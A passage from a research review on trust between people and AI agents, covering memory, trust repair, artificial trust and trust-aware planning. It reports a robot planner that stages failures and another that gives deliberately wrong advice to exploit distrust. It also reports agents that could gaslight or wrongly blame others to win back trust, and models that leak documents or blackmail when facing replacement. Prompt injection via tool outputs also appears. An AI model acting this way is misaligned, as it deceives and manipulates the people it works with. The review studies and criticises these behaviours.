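Chen then held the number of failures at two and changed only their timing. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D in the games D got right. When D failed in games 1 and 5, the figure was 24%. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen concludes that clustered failures do more lasting harm than the same number spread apart, even though the spread schedule includes a more recent failure. Two failures in a row may be easier to summarise as "D is unreliable", a judgement that then stays in the running summary. Chen did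 not vary the form of the memory, so this explanation is untested.

The timing of the failures changed where the checks went but had little effect on how many there were. Opus made 2.2 checks per game after clustered failures and 2.3 after spread ones, and Sonnet made 2.1 in both cases.

Part of the difference also comes from the averaging. With clustered failures, every game in the average comes after both failures, while with spread failures, three of the nine games come after only one. If Opus had aimed 25% of its checks at D in those three games, as it did after a single failure, and 53% in the other six, as it did after clustered failures, its average would have been about 43%. The averaging could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 53% and 37%. The same calculation for Sonnet gives about 46%, far above the actual 24%, so Sonnet's result is much more convincing.

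The game also provides evidence on whether a good record limits the suspicion caused by later failures. In one schedule, D was right for three games, failed twice and was then right until the end. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures had come at the start. Sonnet showed a weaker version of the same pattern. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite. GPT-5.1 aimed 92% of its checks at D when the failures came after three correct games and 82% when they came at the start, while Gemini's figures were 43% and 21%. An established good record seems to have reduced later suspicion in the Claude models and increased it in the other two.

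However, the failures that followed a good record were also three games more recent. Recency alone might explain why GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of them, but it can't explain why Opus was less suspicious.

Trusting models also scored better. GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule and Flash the lowest. Across the schedules with failures, 84% of GPT-5.1's players survived, compared with 44% of Flash's. Of the Flash players that died, 99% died because nobody had submitted a password. But the game's rules favour trust, since players can die if they hesitate and D was right in at least eight of every eleven games. By contrast, an office agent that double-checks a payment usually delays its team by a few minutes.

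Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the always-reliable schedule five times, so the estimated differences between models are rough. The puzzles were also simple sums. Nobody has shown that people assign suspicion the way any of these models does.

### Longer memory and less cooperation

Chen's players had either some memory or none. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much history AI agents could see, from 0 to 80 previous rounds. They had two or three copies of the same language model play a social dilemma for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. They tested seven models on four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

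With no history, the players mostly defected. A little history made them much more cooperative, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when shown two previous rounds and in 21% when shown 80. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51% to about 10%, and its reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. The other ten combinations stayed highly cooperative.

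Liu and colleagues' explanation is that one defection provokes another, and a long history keeps both visible for many rounds. The players' written reasoning only partly supports this. Words about betrayal and risk were about as common with long histories as with short ones, but words about trust and cooperation became rarer. The players apparently paid less attention to what they could gain together, rather than becoming more fearful.

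A longer history also lengthens the prompt, which could itself confuse a model. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the Trust Game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, and it fell again as they put more of the real rounds back. The content of the history therefore caused much of the drop in cooperation.

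The players may still have been right to react to the real history, because their partners had defected. An agent that works with people should not invent a kinder past, because that would falsify the record.

Another test paired players who could see two rounds of history with players who could see 80. The players with the long memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout-17B. A short memory was risky because the forgiving players who had it kept offering cooperation and often got none in return.

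Reasoning sometimes reduced cooperation. In the game where the effect was largest, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated in just 7% of rounds when it wrote out its reasoning first. It also mattered whether the reasoning looked ahead. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about future rounds, all from one game, and its cooperation when given an 80-round history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. They chose the examples for the reasoning, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned simply to cooperate.

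Cooperation in a game is not the same as trust, and a move in a game is never ambiguous in the way Ana's curt message is. But the study shows a danger for an agent that rereads its whole history with someone before each decision. A quarrel in March could still affect how it treats that person in November. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which a very long memory reduced cooperation between people.

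### What a stored record should forget

A designer can gradually reduce the influence of old events. In the Beta model, this means multiplying α and β by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.98, before each update. After 50 tasks, an event has about a third of its original weight.

With decay, Ana's estimated trust would adjust faster after the software update that left her agent right only half the time. It would fall to 0.50 in about 40 tasks instead of about 150. But each failure would also matter more, because the totals never grow large. Just before the update, one failure would lower her estimated trust by 0.032 instead of 0.013.

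Decay also makes order matter, but perhaps in the wrong direction. With the same decay, the five successes and five failures from the start of this section leave trust at 0.48 if the failures come last and 0.50 if they come first, whereas people in the experiment on early breaches judged the early offender more harshly. A model might need a separate, slowly changing term for the first impression to fit both patterns.

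Modellers must also choose whether events fade with time or with use. If α and β shrink by the same proportion while Ana is on holiday, her estimated trust stays the same but becomes less certain, so the next event moves it further. That seems reasonable. A negative balance of relationship equity would instead drift towards zero, so a grudge would appear to heal by itself, even if Ana had quietly stopped giving the agent work. The customers who avoided a firm more as time passed are a reason not to assume that grudges fade.

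A window that keeps only the latest events is simpler, but it can hide rare failures. An agent that gets one reconciliation in 50 wrong will make no errors in about two-thirds of 20-task windows. A short window might still be right for deciding how warmly to answer Ana today, but estimating the agent's error rate requires a much longer one.

Summaries save space but can turn a few events into a character judgement. For example, the summary "The agent is unreliable with euros" leaves out that both errors came from one exchange-rate table that had stopped updating. Failures that occur close together often share a cause. If someone has fixed the table, two errors in successive weeks may be less worrying than two unrelated errors months apart. Sonnet reacted the opposite way in Chen's game. A summary should keep the number of failures, their dates, their causes and whether anyone has fixed them.

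An agent can forgive an offence without forgetting it, by keeping the record but not acting on it. If Ana snapped at the agent during the year-end rush, it could stop counting that against her after a few normal weeks, or delete the entry if she asked. The agent should be much slower to forget its own mistakes, because it needs them to judge how much she should rely on it. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting and better summaries as topics for future research, but they tested neither.

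### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Old failures fade slowly, but an agent can also try to repair trust directly. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) uses "repair" to mean rebuilding trust after a violation, rather than forming it for the first time. A 2020 paper by de Visser and colleagues lists 15 repair methods, many of them variations on an apology or a denial. The table shows what seven of these methods might look like after Ana's agent uses the wrong exchange rate.

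| Method | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Apology | "I used the wrong rate. I'm sorry." |
| Apology with a promise to improve | "I'm sorry. From now on I will check each rate against the bank's." |
| Explanation | "The rate table stopped updating on Friday." |
| Denial that blames someone else | "That was not my error. The bank sent the wrong rate." |
| Playing down the error | "The difference was only a few pounds." |
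| Statement of proficiency | "I am very experienced with foreign currency." |
| Denying that any error occurred | "The rate was correct." |

Any of these messages could raise Ana's trust if she believed it. An accurate explanation or a promise the agent keeps would also help her judge the next reconciliation. The last message, the "gas-lighting" on the 2020 list, would mislead her. The list does not recommend every method on it, but an agent that chose methods only for their effect on trust would have no reason to rule out lying to her.

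Experiments have not found one method of repairing trust that works best. The best choice may depend largely on whether the violation was a failure of competence or of integrity. Some studies suggest that apologies work better for failures of competence and denials for failures of integrity, while others report the opposite, according to Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. One argument for a difference is that people can excuse a single mistake by a competent worker but tend to see a single lie as a sign of dishonesty, so admitting to a lie does more damage to trust.

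Kox and colleagues compared an error with a deliberate choice in an experiment where 44 students each went on two virtual military missions with a partner that was supposed to detect explosives. The partner was a robot for half the students and a virtual human for the other half. On each mission an explosion went off a few metres ahead. On one mission the partner then admitted it had advised the student wrongly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

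| Explanation and quality rated | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error restored ratings of benevolence and integrity almost completely, and ratings of ability partly. Explaining a choice restored only part of the ability rating, and the benevolence rating fell further. Results did not differ significantly between robot and human partners, perhaps because both were characters on a screen.

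The recovery in ability is odd, because the partner had just said that its sensor was too weak for the job. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The admission also resembled an apology. Every message included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from carrying on with the mission.

Explanations can also prevent a loss of trust. An earlier experiment, reported in *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), sent 82 people on a virtual mission with a robot that left the agreed route. The robot gave half of them regular updates and explained that it had found a faster way because a river had dried up. It told the others nothing. Right after the change of route, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher on a seven-point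 scale than those who hadn't. The gap narrowed to 0.8 points by the end.

For half the participants in each group, the river had not fully dried up and the mission failed. Their final ratings were 1.6 points lower than those of participants whose mission succeeded, and the explanation did not significantly change this difference. So until participants learned the result, the explanation had preserved trust in a bad decision as well as in a good one.

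An explanation may also take time to work. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that refused a request for help halfway through. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end, trust had recovered to 6.2 without it and 7.9 with it.

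A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed a weaker effect. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues treat this as further support because only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size. The robot also broke trust only once and came back to help after 30 seconds. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated trust repeatedly, and no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored people's belief in its integrity.

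They also cite a study by Bai and Chen in which explanations worked best when the robot blamed outside causes and worst when it admitted a failure of integrity. If that holds generally, an agent that learned from people's reactions would come to blame the bank even when the bank was not at fault.

A rise in trust after a repair doesn't show that the agent deserved more trust. In the explosives experiment, students gave their last ratings before they learned whether the partner's next instruction was sound. Their trust rose because of what the partner had said, although its sensor was as weak as before. An agent deserves to have trust repaired when trust has fallen below what its record supports, or when it has fixed the fault and can show that it has.

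The stored record should therefore keep what an agent says to repair trust separate from evidence that it has improved. If an error counts −1 and an apology +1, an agent that makes the same mistake every Friday and apologises every Monday returns to a balance of zero each week. The agent could log the apology as an open promise to Ana and close it only after a set number of correct reconciliations of the same kind.

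## The agent's own trust in its human partners

The agent has to decide how far to rely on its human partners' promises. If Ana says she will enter the codes for three new suppliers by Friday, the agent can leave the job to her, remind her, check her work or do the job itself. It chooses using an estimate of how far it can rely on her, called artificial trust. Researchers have studied artificial trust much less than people's trust in machines. One of the fullest accounts comes from Carolina Centeio Jorge, Myrthe Tielman, Catholijn Jonker and colleagues at Delft University of Technology.

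### Whether a person can do a task, and whether they will

Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, divide artificial trust in a person into the belief that they can do a task (competence) and the belief that they will do it (willingness). The distinction comes from earlier work on software agents by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone.

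An agent can't directly observe a human partner's competence or willingness, so it infers hidden traits ("krypta") from visible cues ("manifesta") and bases its beliefs about competence and willingness on those traits. Ability bears on competence, while benevolence and integrity bear on willingness. Fast, accurate work is a cue to ability. Dropping tasks after accepting them suggests low integrity, and helping one teammate more than the others suggests benevolence towards that teammate.

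People also weigh the effort a task takes against what they get out of it. A skilled, honest and kind bookkeeper may still put off a dull job. The model includes this as "strategy", but how an agent could observe it is still an open question.

### One decision, from cue to choice

Suppose the agent has asked Ana for a supplier code 20 times. She entered 18 codes by the deadline, and four of those were wrong. The agent treats the deadlines she met as a cue to her integrity and estimates her willingness at 18/20, or 0.90. It treats her errors as a cue to her ability and estimates her competence at 14/18, or 0.78. It then multiplies the two to get a 0.70 chance that she will enter a correct code on time.

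Her colleague Ben has also supplied 14 correct codes out of 20. He made no errors but missed six deadlines, so his willingness is 0.70 and his competence is 1.00, which again gives a product of 0.70.

If a code is missing or wrong, the firm loses 30 minutes later. The agent can add a validation step, which takes three minutes and catches every wrong code, or send a reminder, which takes one minute and always works. The table shows the expected time lost under each choice, in minutes.

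| Partner | No support | Validation | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Ben | 9.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

Validating Ana's codes takes three minutes and leaves a 10% chance of losing 30 minutes because she didn't enter a code. The agent should validate her codes and remind Ben about his. If it had stored only the 0.70, it would have treated them the same way and been wrong about at least one of them.

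The cues still don't show why Ben missed his deadlines. If all six fell in payroll week, he may be as willing as Ana but busier, and the agent could ask him in a different week. If he answers everyone's requests except the agent's, he may dislike working with it.

The table also accounts only for time saved. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) point out that a designer must choose what to aim for, because the division of work that performs best may not be the safest or the one people like most. Ben, for example, may hate reminders. They add that no one can look up a person's true trustworthiness to check the agent's estimate, so they would judge a model by whether it improves the team's performance and people's satisfaction and trust.

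### People in a simulated supermarket

*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) explores the cues with an experiment in which 54 people each spent ten minutes in a simulated supermarket. Two scripted agents, X and Z, asked for products. The person chose which agent to help, fetched the product and pressed a button to report the delivery. They could also give up, or lie by pressing the button without bringing the right product. A success earned the person and the team 10 points each. A lie also earned the person 10 points but took 5 from the team, and giving up took 5 from each.

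Each cue was calculated from the logs. For example, the cue to benevolence towards X was the share of a person's successful deliveries that went to X, and one cue to integrity was the share of accepted tasks that ended in a lie. Participants then rated their own ability, benevolence and integrity. Their overall self-ratings correlated at 0.5 with the share of X's requests that they fulfilled. The correlations for single traits were weaker, at 0.3 for benevolence and no more than 0.2 for any cue to ability or integrity.

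The integrity cues could hardly have worked, because very few participants lied or gave up. They earned as much by lying as by making an honest delivery, but they were on a call with an experimenter and may have felt watched.

Greater goodwill did not clearly lead to more help either. A group instructed to imagine that X was a friend rated their benevolence towards X at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.6 in a group without that instruction, but X received about 60% of the successful deliveries in both groups.

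Most people seem to have played for points. Of the 50 who answered a question about their goals, 39 ticked collecting as many products as possible, about half ticked collecting the easiest ones, and only two ticked helping X in particular. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that strategy explained what people did more than character did. An agent that took each refusal as ill will would have misjudged many of these people, especially as the game counted every choice to help Z as a rejection of X.

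In the doctoral thesis *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) suggests a simpler way to gather evidence, which is to ask people directly what they can do and are willing to do. Ben could explain payroll week in one sentence. One of the thesis's studies found that people wanted an artificial teammate to consider their willingness only when the work was not critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency.

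### Trust inside language models

The replies of an assistant built on a language model depend on how much it relies on what people tell it, even if it never calculates a competence or willingness score. Researchers have begun to look for this reliance in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examines which theory of trust these activations resemble, using GPT-J-6B, a small model from 2021. For each concept, such as competence, the researchers collected 100 one-line stories in which a colleague shows it and 100 in which a colleague shows the opposite. The difference between the two sets' average activations is a direction that represents the concept. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical.

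The direction for trust was closest to the concepts in Castelfranchi's theory, which bases trust on competence and willingness. The average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.45 for Mayer and colleagues' theory, which came last of five. Two of the nine concepts assigned to Mayer and colleagues explain the gap. Benevolence scored −0.14 and risk −0.85, and without them the average would be 0.72. The stories about risk also showed someone taking a risk to help a colleague, whereas Mayer and colleagues meant the risk that the colleague lets you down. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which theory the model resembles, and it does not show whether the model uses that theory to decide whom to believe.

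Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, went further by changing the activations and observing the effect. They count an agent as trusting its user when it acts on a claim it can't verify. An agent that distrusts its user can still carry out the request. Suppose Ana says she has backed up last year's ledger and asks the agent to clear the original off the shared drive. A trusting agent deletes the original, while a distrusting one moves it to an archive in case the backup failed.

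They built 2,000 conversations, each with a trusting and a distrusting reply to the same request, and used 1,800 of them to train "steering" vectors for six models. As the model runs, the vector v for each layer is added to that layer's activations h:

h ← h + αv

The model's weights stay the same. A positive α should make replies more trusting and a negative α should make them less trusting. On the other 200 conversations, both effects appeared in all six models.

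The vectors came from everyday conversations, but they also changed behaviour in safety tests. Lowering trust by setting α to −2 cut Llama-3.1-70B's score for carrying out harmful requests from 25.5% to 11.2%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the same setting cut the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, such as a list of bank transactions, from 33.6% to 7.1%. Raising trust made most models more harmful. A milder setting of −1 only slightly reduced most models' performance on harmless tasks, while −2 reduced it more.

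The protection against hidden instructions came from distrusting the tool outputs. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust only in the user's messages, the attacks worked as well as before. In another test, models learned that they were about to be replaced. Raising trust increased leaks of confidential documents to an outsider who requested them, but it did not increase blackmail, which nobody had requested.

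The vector therefore seems to control how readily a model acts on what anyone tells it, rather than how much it trusts a particular person. Lasnier and colleagues suggest setting trust separately for each source, so an agent could trust Ana more than a web page. But the vector can't make trust more accurate, because turning it down would make an agent doubt Ana's true claims along with any false ones. The experiments also did not test whether models trusted the right users. The vector may also capture general doubt, although it is nearly unrelated to the directions that earlier studies found for refusal and sycophancy.

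### Reading the evidence and acting on it

Whether models rely on partners by the right amount is a separate question, and answering it requires a standard of what is right. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect simulated partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over. Each scenario states how the partners perform, what every action costs and what feedback it brings. This made it possible to calculate the cheapest choice exactly:

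expected cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best later choices, given the feedback the action brings

The table shows how often seven models made all three decisions correctly. The last column comes from 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner or in the rules behind it. A model passed a pair if it made the cheapest choice in both.

| Model | All three decisions right | Both histories right |
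|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 80.6% |

In every pair, Gemini, DeepSeek and Sonnet changed their choice when they should have and kept it otherwise. They interpreted the evidence correctly but did not always make the best choice. In one pair, the cheapest choice was an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and a performance-based contract after the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after the success and a guaranteed one after the failure, so both times they paid for more protection than they needed.

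The models also bought needless tests. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to test neither of two contributors, but Sonnet bought a test in 29 of these and Gemini in 26. Across all the models, 61 of 108 needless tests would not have reduced later losses even if they had been free. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced expected later losses by only 0.046.

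Frequent checking can come from distrust or from misjudging the value of a check. Chen compares each model with a memoryless copy, which accounts for the model's habitual checking but can't show whether the remaining checks were worth making.

Some models overlooked what they could learn by delegating. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more at the time but revealed how good a partner was. Sol chose it all 15 times, Sonnet once and Haiku never. In seven matching scenarios, a paid audit was the best way to learn about a partner, and Sonnet bought it every time. Sonnet seems to have taken the value of information into account only when the option was labelled as a check.

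Better estimates of the partners did not solve the problem. For 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. A designer might do better to have ordinary code calculate the expected costs, as in the table for Ana and Ben. Finding the costs would be harder, because they were given in these scenarios but are not given in an office.

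### Bias in models' trust

Models may also respond to facts unrelated to a person's reliability. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, ran 43,200 simulations in which five models judged a person from a description, for example by deciding how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied in the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as gender, age and religion. The study also had 1,000 people make the same kinds of judgement.

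The models responded to character more strongly and consistently than people did. But most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Describing the applicant as Jewish rather than Christian raised the loan by about $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. In a scenario about a charitable donation, being 60 instead of 20 raised the amount by up to $1,700. The judgements of babysitters, trip guides and senior managers showed little demographic bias, with a few exceptions.

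People showed weaker and less consistent biases. But the study had far fewer human answers than simulated ones, so it could more easily have missed a bias in people.

These were one-off judgements of strangers, and a long record of someone's work might outweigh them. But a biased first estimate can affect what goes into the record. If an agent starts a young woman at a lower level of trust and gives her fewer tasks, she has fewer chances to prove it wrong. Starting everyone at the same level would help, as would leaving gender, age and religion out of the estimate. Names and writing style can still reveal them, so the designer should also compare how much work the agent delegates to different groups.

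### Newcomers, old mistakes and saved-up credit

Even an unbiased agent knows little about someone new. Suppose it uses a Beta model in which α and β start at 1, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. A newcomer who has done two tasks correctly gets an estimated success rate of 0.75, with a 95% range from 0.29 to 0.99. A colleague with 180 successes in 200 tasks gets 0.90, with a range from 0.85 to 0.93. If the agent stored only the estimates, the newcomer would look a little worse than the colleague, even though two tasks are hardly enough to compare them.

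When the agent stores the range alongside its estimate, it can give the newcomer a small, reversible task and check the result. Whether the newcomer succeeds or fails, the agent learns something about them that it wouldn't learn by doing the task itself.

Old mistakes cause the opposite problem, because they can lower trust in a person for unrelated work. If Ana moves to payroll and another agent reads her score of 0.70, her errors with supplier codes will count against her there. The traits that matter can also change with the task. Centeio Jorge gives the example of a job that only requires being somewhere on time, where punctuality may be the only relevant trait.

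An agent should therefore keep a separate estimate for each kind of task. But it then has to treat Ana as a newcomer again whenever her work changes. As a compromise, it can base its starting estimate for a new kind of task on closely related ones, but keep the range wide.

A partner could also build up a good record in order to exploit it. The closest evidence comes from AI agents dealing with other AI agents. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), models read how their peers had answered earlier questions and wrote a profile of each peer's reliability before answering a new question. When three peers were deceptive and one was honest, the profiles raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on hard science questions from 87.5% to 97.5%.

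They then switched the roles, so that the peer with the good record was wrong and the one with the bad record was right. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. In a similar test, small models trained without profiles lost at most 11 percentage points, because they had mostly ignored their peers' records. Relying on past behaviour therefore protects an agent from known deceivers but exposes it to new ones. Zhou and colleagues warn that trust mechanisms could be used for manipulation.

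Suppose someone submits 200 honest expense claims for about £20 each and then a false one for £20,000. After the 200 honest claims, the Beta model above puts the chance that the next claim is false at 1 in 202. The expected loss is therefore about 10p on a £20 claim but £99 on the £20,000 one, so if a check costs £10, the agent should check the large claim. The true risk is probably higher, since a deceiver would choose to cheat when the claim was large. Honesty over £20 is also weak evidence of honesty over £20,000, so the agent should estimate the risk for large claims separately.

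Most partners are not planning fraud, and treating them as suspects would damage the goodwill the agent is trying to keep. The agent can avoid singling anyone out by checking every claim above a fixed amount, whoever submits it.

### Records that people can contest

Centeio Jorge warns that machines with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. Centeio Jorge and colleagues argue for one safeguard, which is to let people step in when they disagree with the agent's assessment of them. The researchers proposed a study in which participants could change the division of work by correcting the agent's estimate of their willingness.

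Such a correction can change the agent's decision. Suppose Ana sees the four errors on her record and explains that two came from an out-of-date supplier list the agent had given her. The agent's estimate of her competence rises from 0.78 to 0.89. The expected time lost falls to 6.0 minutes with no support and to 4.3 with a reminder, and stays at 6.0 with validation. The agent should now remind her instead of validating her codes.

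Ana could not have made this correction if she had seen only the score. She needed to see the events behind it, the causes the agent assigned to them and the decisions that followed. A person, not the agent, should settle any dispute that could affect her job, because the agent may be defending its own mistake. Unrestricted editing would let a dishonest partner remove warning signs, so Ana's explanation should appear beside the original entry until someone has reviewed it.

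The record should not also be used as a performance review. If Ana knows her manager will read it, she has a reason to overstate her willingness and hide her mistakes, which would make the agent's estimates less accurate.

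## Choosing actions with a trust estimate

The agent used its trust in Ana to choose between validating her supplier codes and reminding her about them. Many of its other choices depend on Ana's trust in the agent. That trust is harder to account for when planning, because the agent can't observe it and changes it with almost everything it does. Ana will probably refuse if the agent asks to take over the payment run in its first week, but she may agree if it does some smaller jobs well first.

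### Planning when trust is hidden

Suppose the agent could take over two of Ana's jobs this week. A sterling reconciliation would save her 20 minutes, and she always lets the agent do it. The payment run would save her 60 minutes, but she hands it over with probability 0.9 if her trust is high and 0.3 if it is low. The agent thinks high and low trust are equally likely.

If the agent asks for the payment run first, it has a 0.6 chance of getting it, so the expected saving over both jobs is 36 + 20 = 56 minutes. If it does the reconciliation first, and this success raises the chance of high trust to 0.75, its chance of getting the payment run is also 0.75, and the expected saving is 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. An agent that considered only the next job would ask for the payment run first, because 36 is more than 20.

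Ana's answer is also evidence about her trust. If the agent asks for the payment run at the start and she refuses, the chance that her trust is high falls from 0.5 to 0.125 by Bayes' rule. If she agrees, the chance rises to 0.75.

The general form of this calculation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent can't see part of the situation, in this case the partner's trust. Like OPTIMo, the agent holds a belief b, a probability for each level of trust θ. It also needs a trust dynamics model, which predicts how trust changes after each outcome, and a trust-behaviour model, which predicts what the person does at each level of trust. When the agent takes action a, the person responds with h and the outcome is e, the new belief is

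b′(θ′) ∝ Σ P(θ′ | θ, e) · P(h | θ, a) · b(θ)

The sum runs over every old level of trust θ, and the sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The agent then picks the action with the best expected total:

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ · expected V(b′) ]

R is the expected immediate reward, and γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The last term averages over everything the person might do and every outcome that might follow. If R measures only the task, as in the example, trust matters only because it changes what the person will let the agent do.

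### The table-clearing robot

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this kind for a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can leave it alone or step in and move the object themselves. The team earns these rewards:

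| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot clears it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues fitted both models to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object. In the trust-behaviour model, trust determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed. Someone who thinks the robot has a 75% chance of succeeding with the glass expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 9 = 0 from leaving it alone, the same as from stepping in, so the model predicts that they step in half the time. At 90%, it predicts that they step in 14% of the time. This model fitted people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

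The experiment compared the planner with a robot that ignored trust. It involved 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot arm. Neither robot dropped anything. The robot that ignored trust took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The planner began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people who worked with the planner stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. The planner's teams earned significantly more in both settings.

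Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The planner seems to have gained mainly by waiting to reach for the glass until trust had time to rise. A fixed rule of starting with the safest objects would have produced much the same order, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Because the robot never failed, people were always wrong to step in, so anything that discouraged them from doing so would have improved the score.

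Chen and colleagues used simulation to study a robot that does fail. If the robot drops the glass 90% of the time, leaving it alone is worth −7.8 on average, and the person should step in. They also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so that deliberately dropping one lost less reward. The robot then reached for the can first. If the simulated person left it alone, the planner inferred that their trust was high and had the robot drop the bottles deliberately, to make the person more likely to step in for the glass. If the person stepped in for the can, their trust was already low and there was no need to lower it.

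A second planner maximised trust instead of reward. It reached for the glass first, because the person was most likely to step in while trust was low and an early failure would reduce trust less than a later one. Over 10,000 runs each, the planner that maximised performance averaged −1.36 and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65, so maximising trust alone does not necessarily give the best team performance. However, the gap is small compared with the 9 points lost when the glass breaks, and no people took part in this test.

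The staged failures also work only because the model has a single trust value, so dropping a bottle lowers trust in the robot's handling of glass. A real person might instead conclude that the robot is bad with plastic. Chen and colleagues explain that their arm could not talk. An agent that can write should truthfully warn its partner that it often breaks glasses instead of staging a failure, which gives a false impression of how it handles bottles.

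### A planner that profits from distrust

The trust-behaviour model can matter more than the reward. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites in a town. The robot scans each site and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. If there is a threat, the combined penalty for injury and lost time is 61 points with the gear and 110 without it. If there is no threat, the penalty is 50 points with the gear and 6 without it.

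Trust follows the Beta model, and the person takes the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't take the advice. In the disuse model, they use their own judgement, while in the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a site is safe, and the person's trust is one third. Going without gear would lose 16.4 points on average, and wearing it would lose 51.1. If people do the opposite of advice they distrust, honestly recommending no gear leads to an expected loss of 39.5 points, because the person will probably put the gear on. Recommending the gear reduces the expected loss to 28.0. That advice will probably turn out to be wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the person more likely to do the opposite again at the next site.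 A trust of 0.2 is therefore about as useful to this planner as a trust of 0.8.

Guo and colleagues tried to correct this with a "trust-seeking" bonus. The table shows the average mission reward over 10,000 runs for an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33, with final trust in brackets. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| What the planner assumes distrustful people do | What they actually do | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
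|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| The opposite | Use their own judgement | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |
| Use their own judgement | Use their own judgement | −711 (0.48) | −713 (0.48) |
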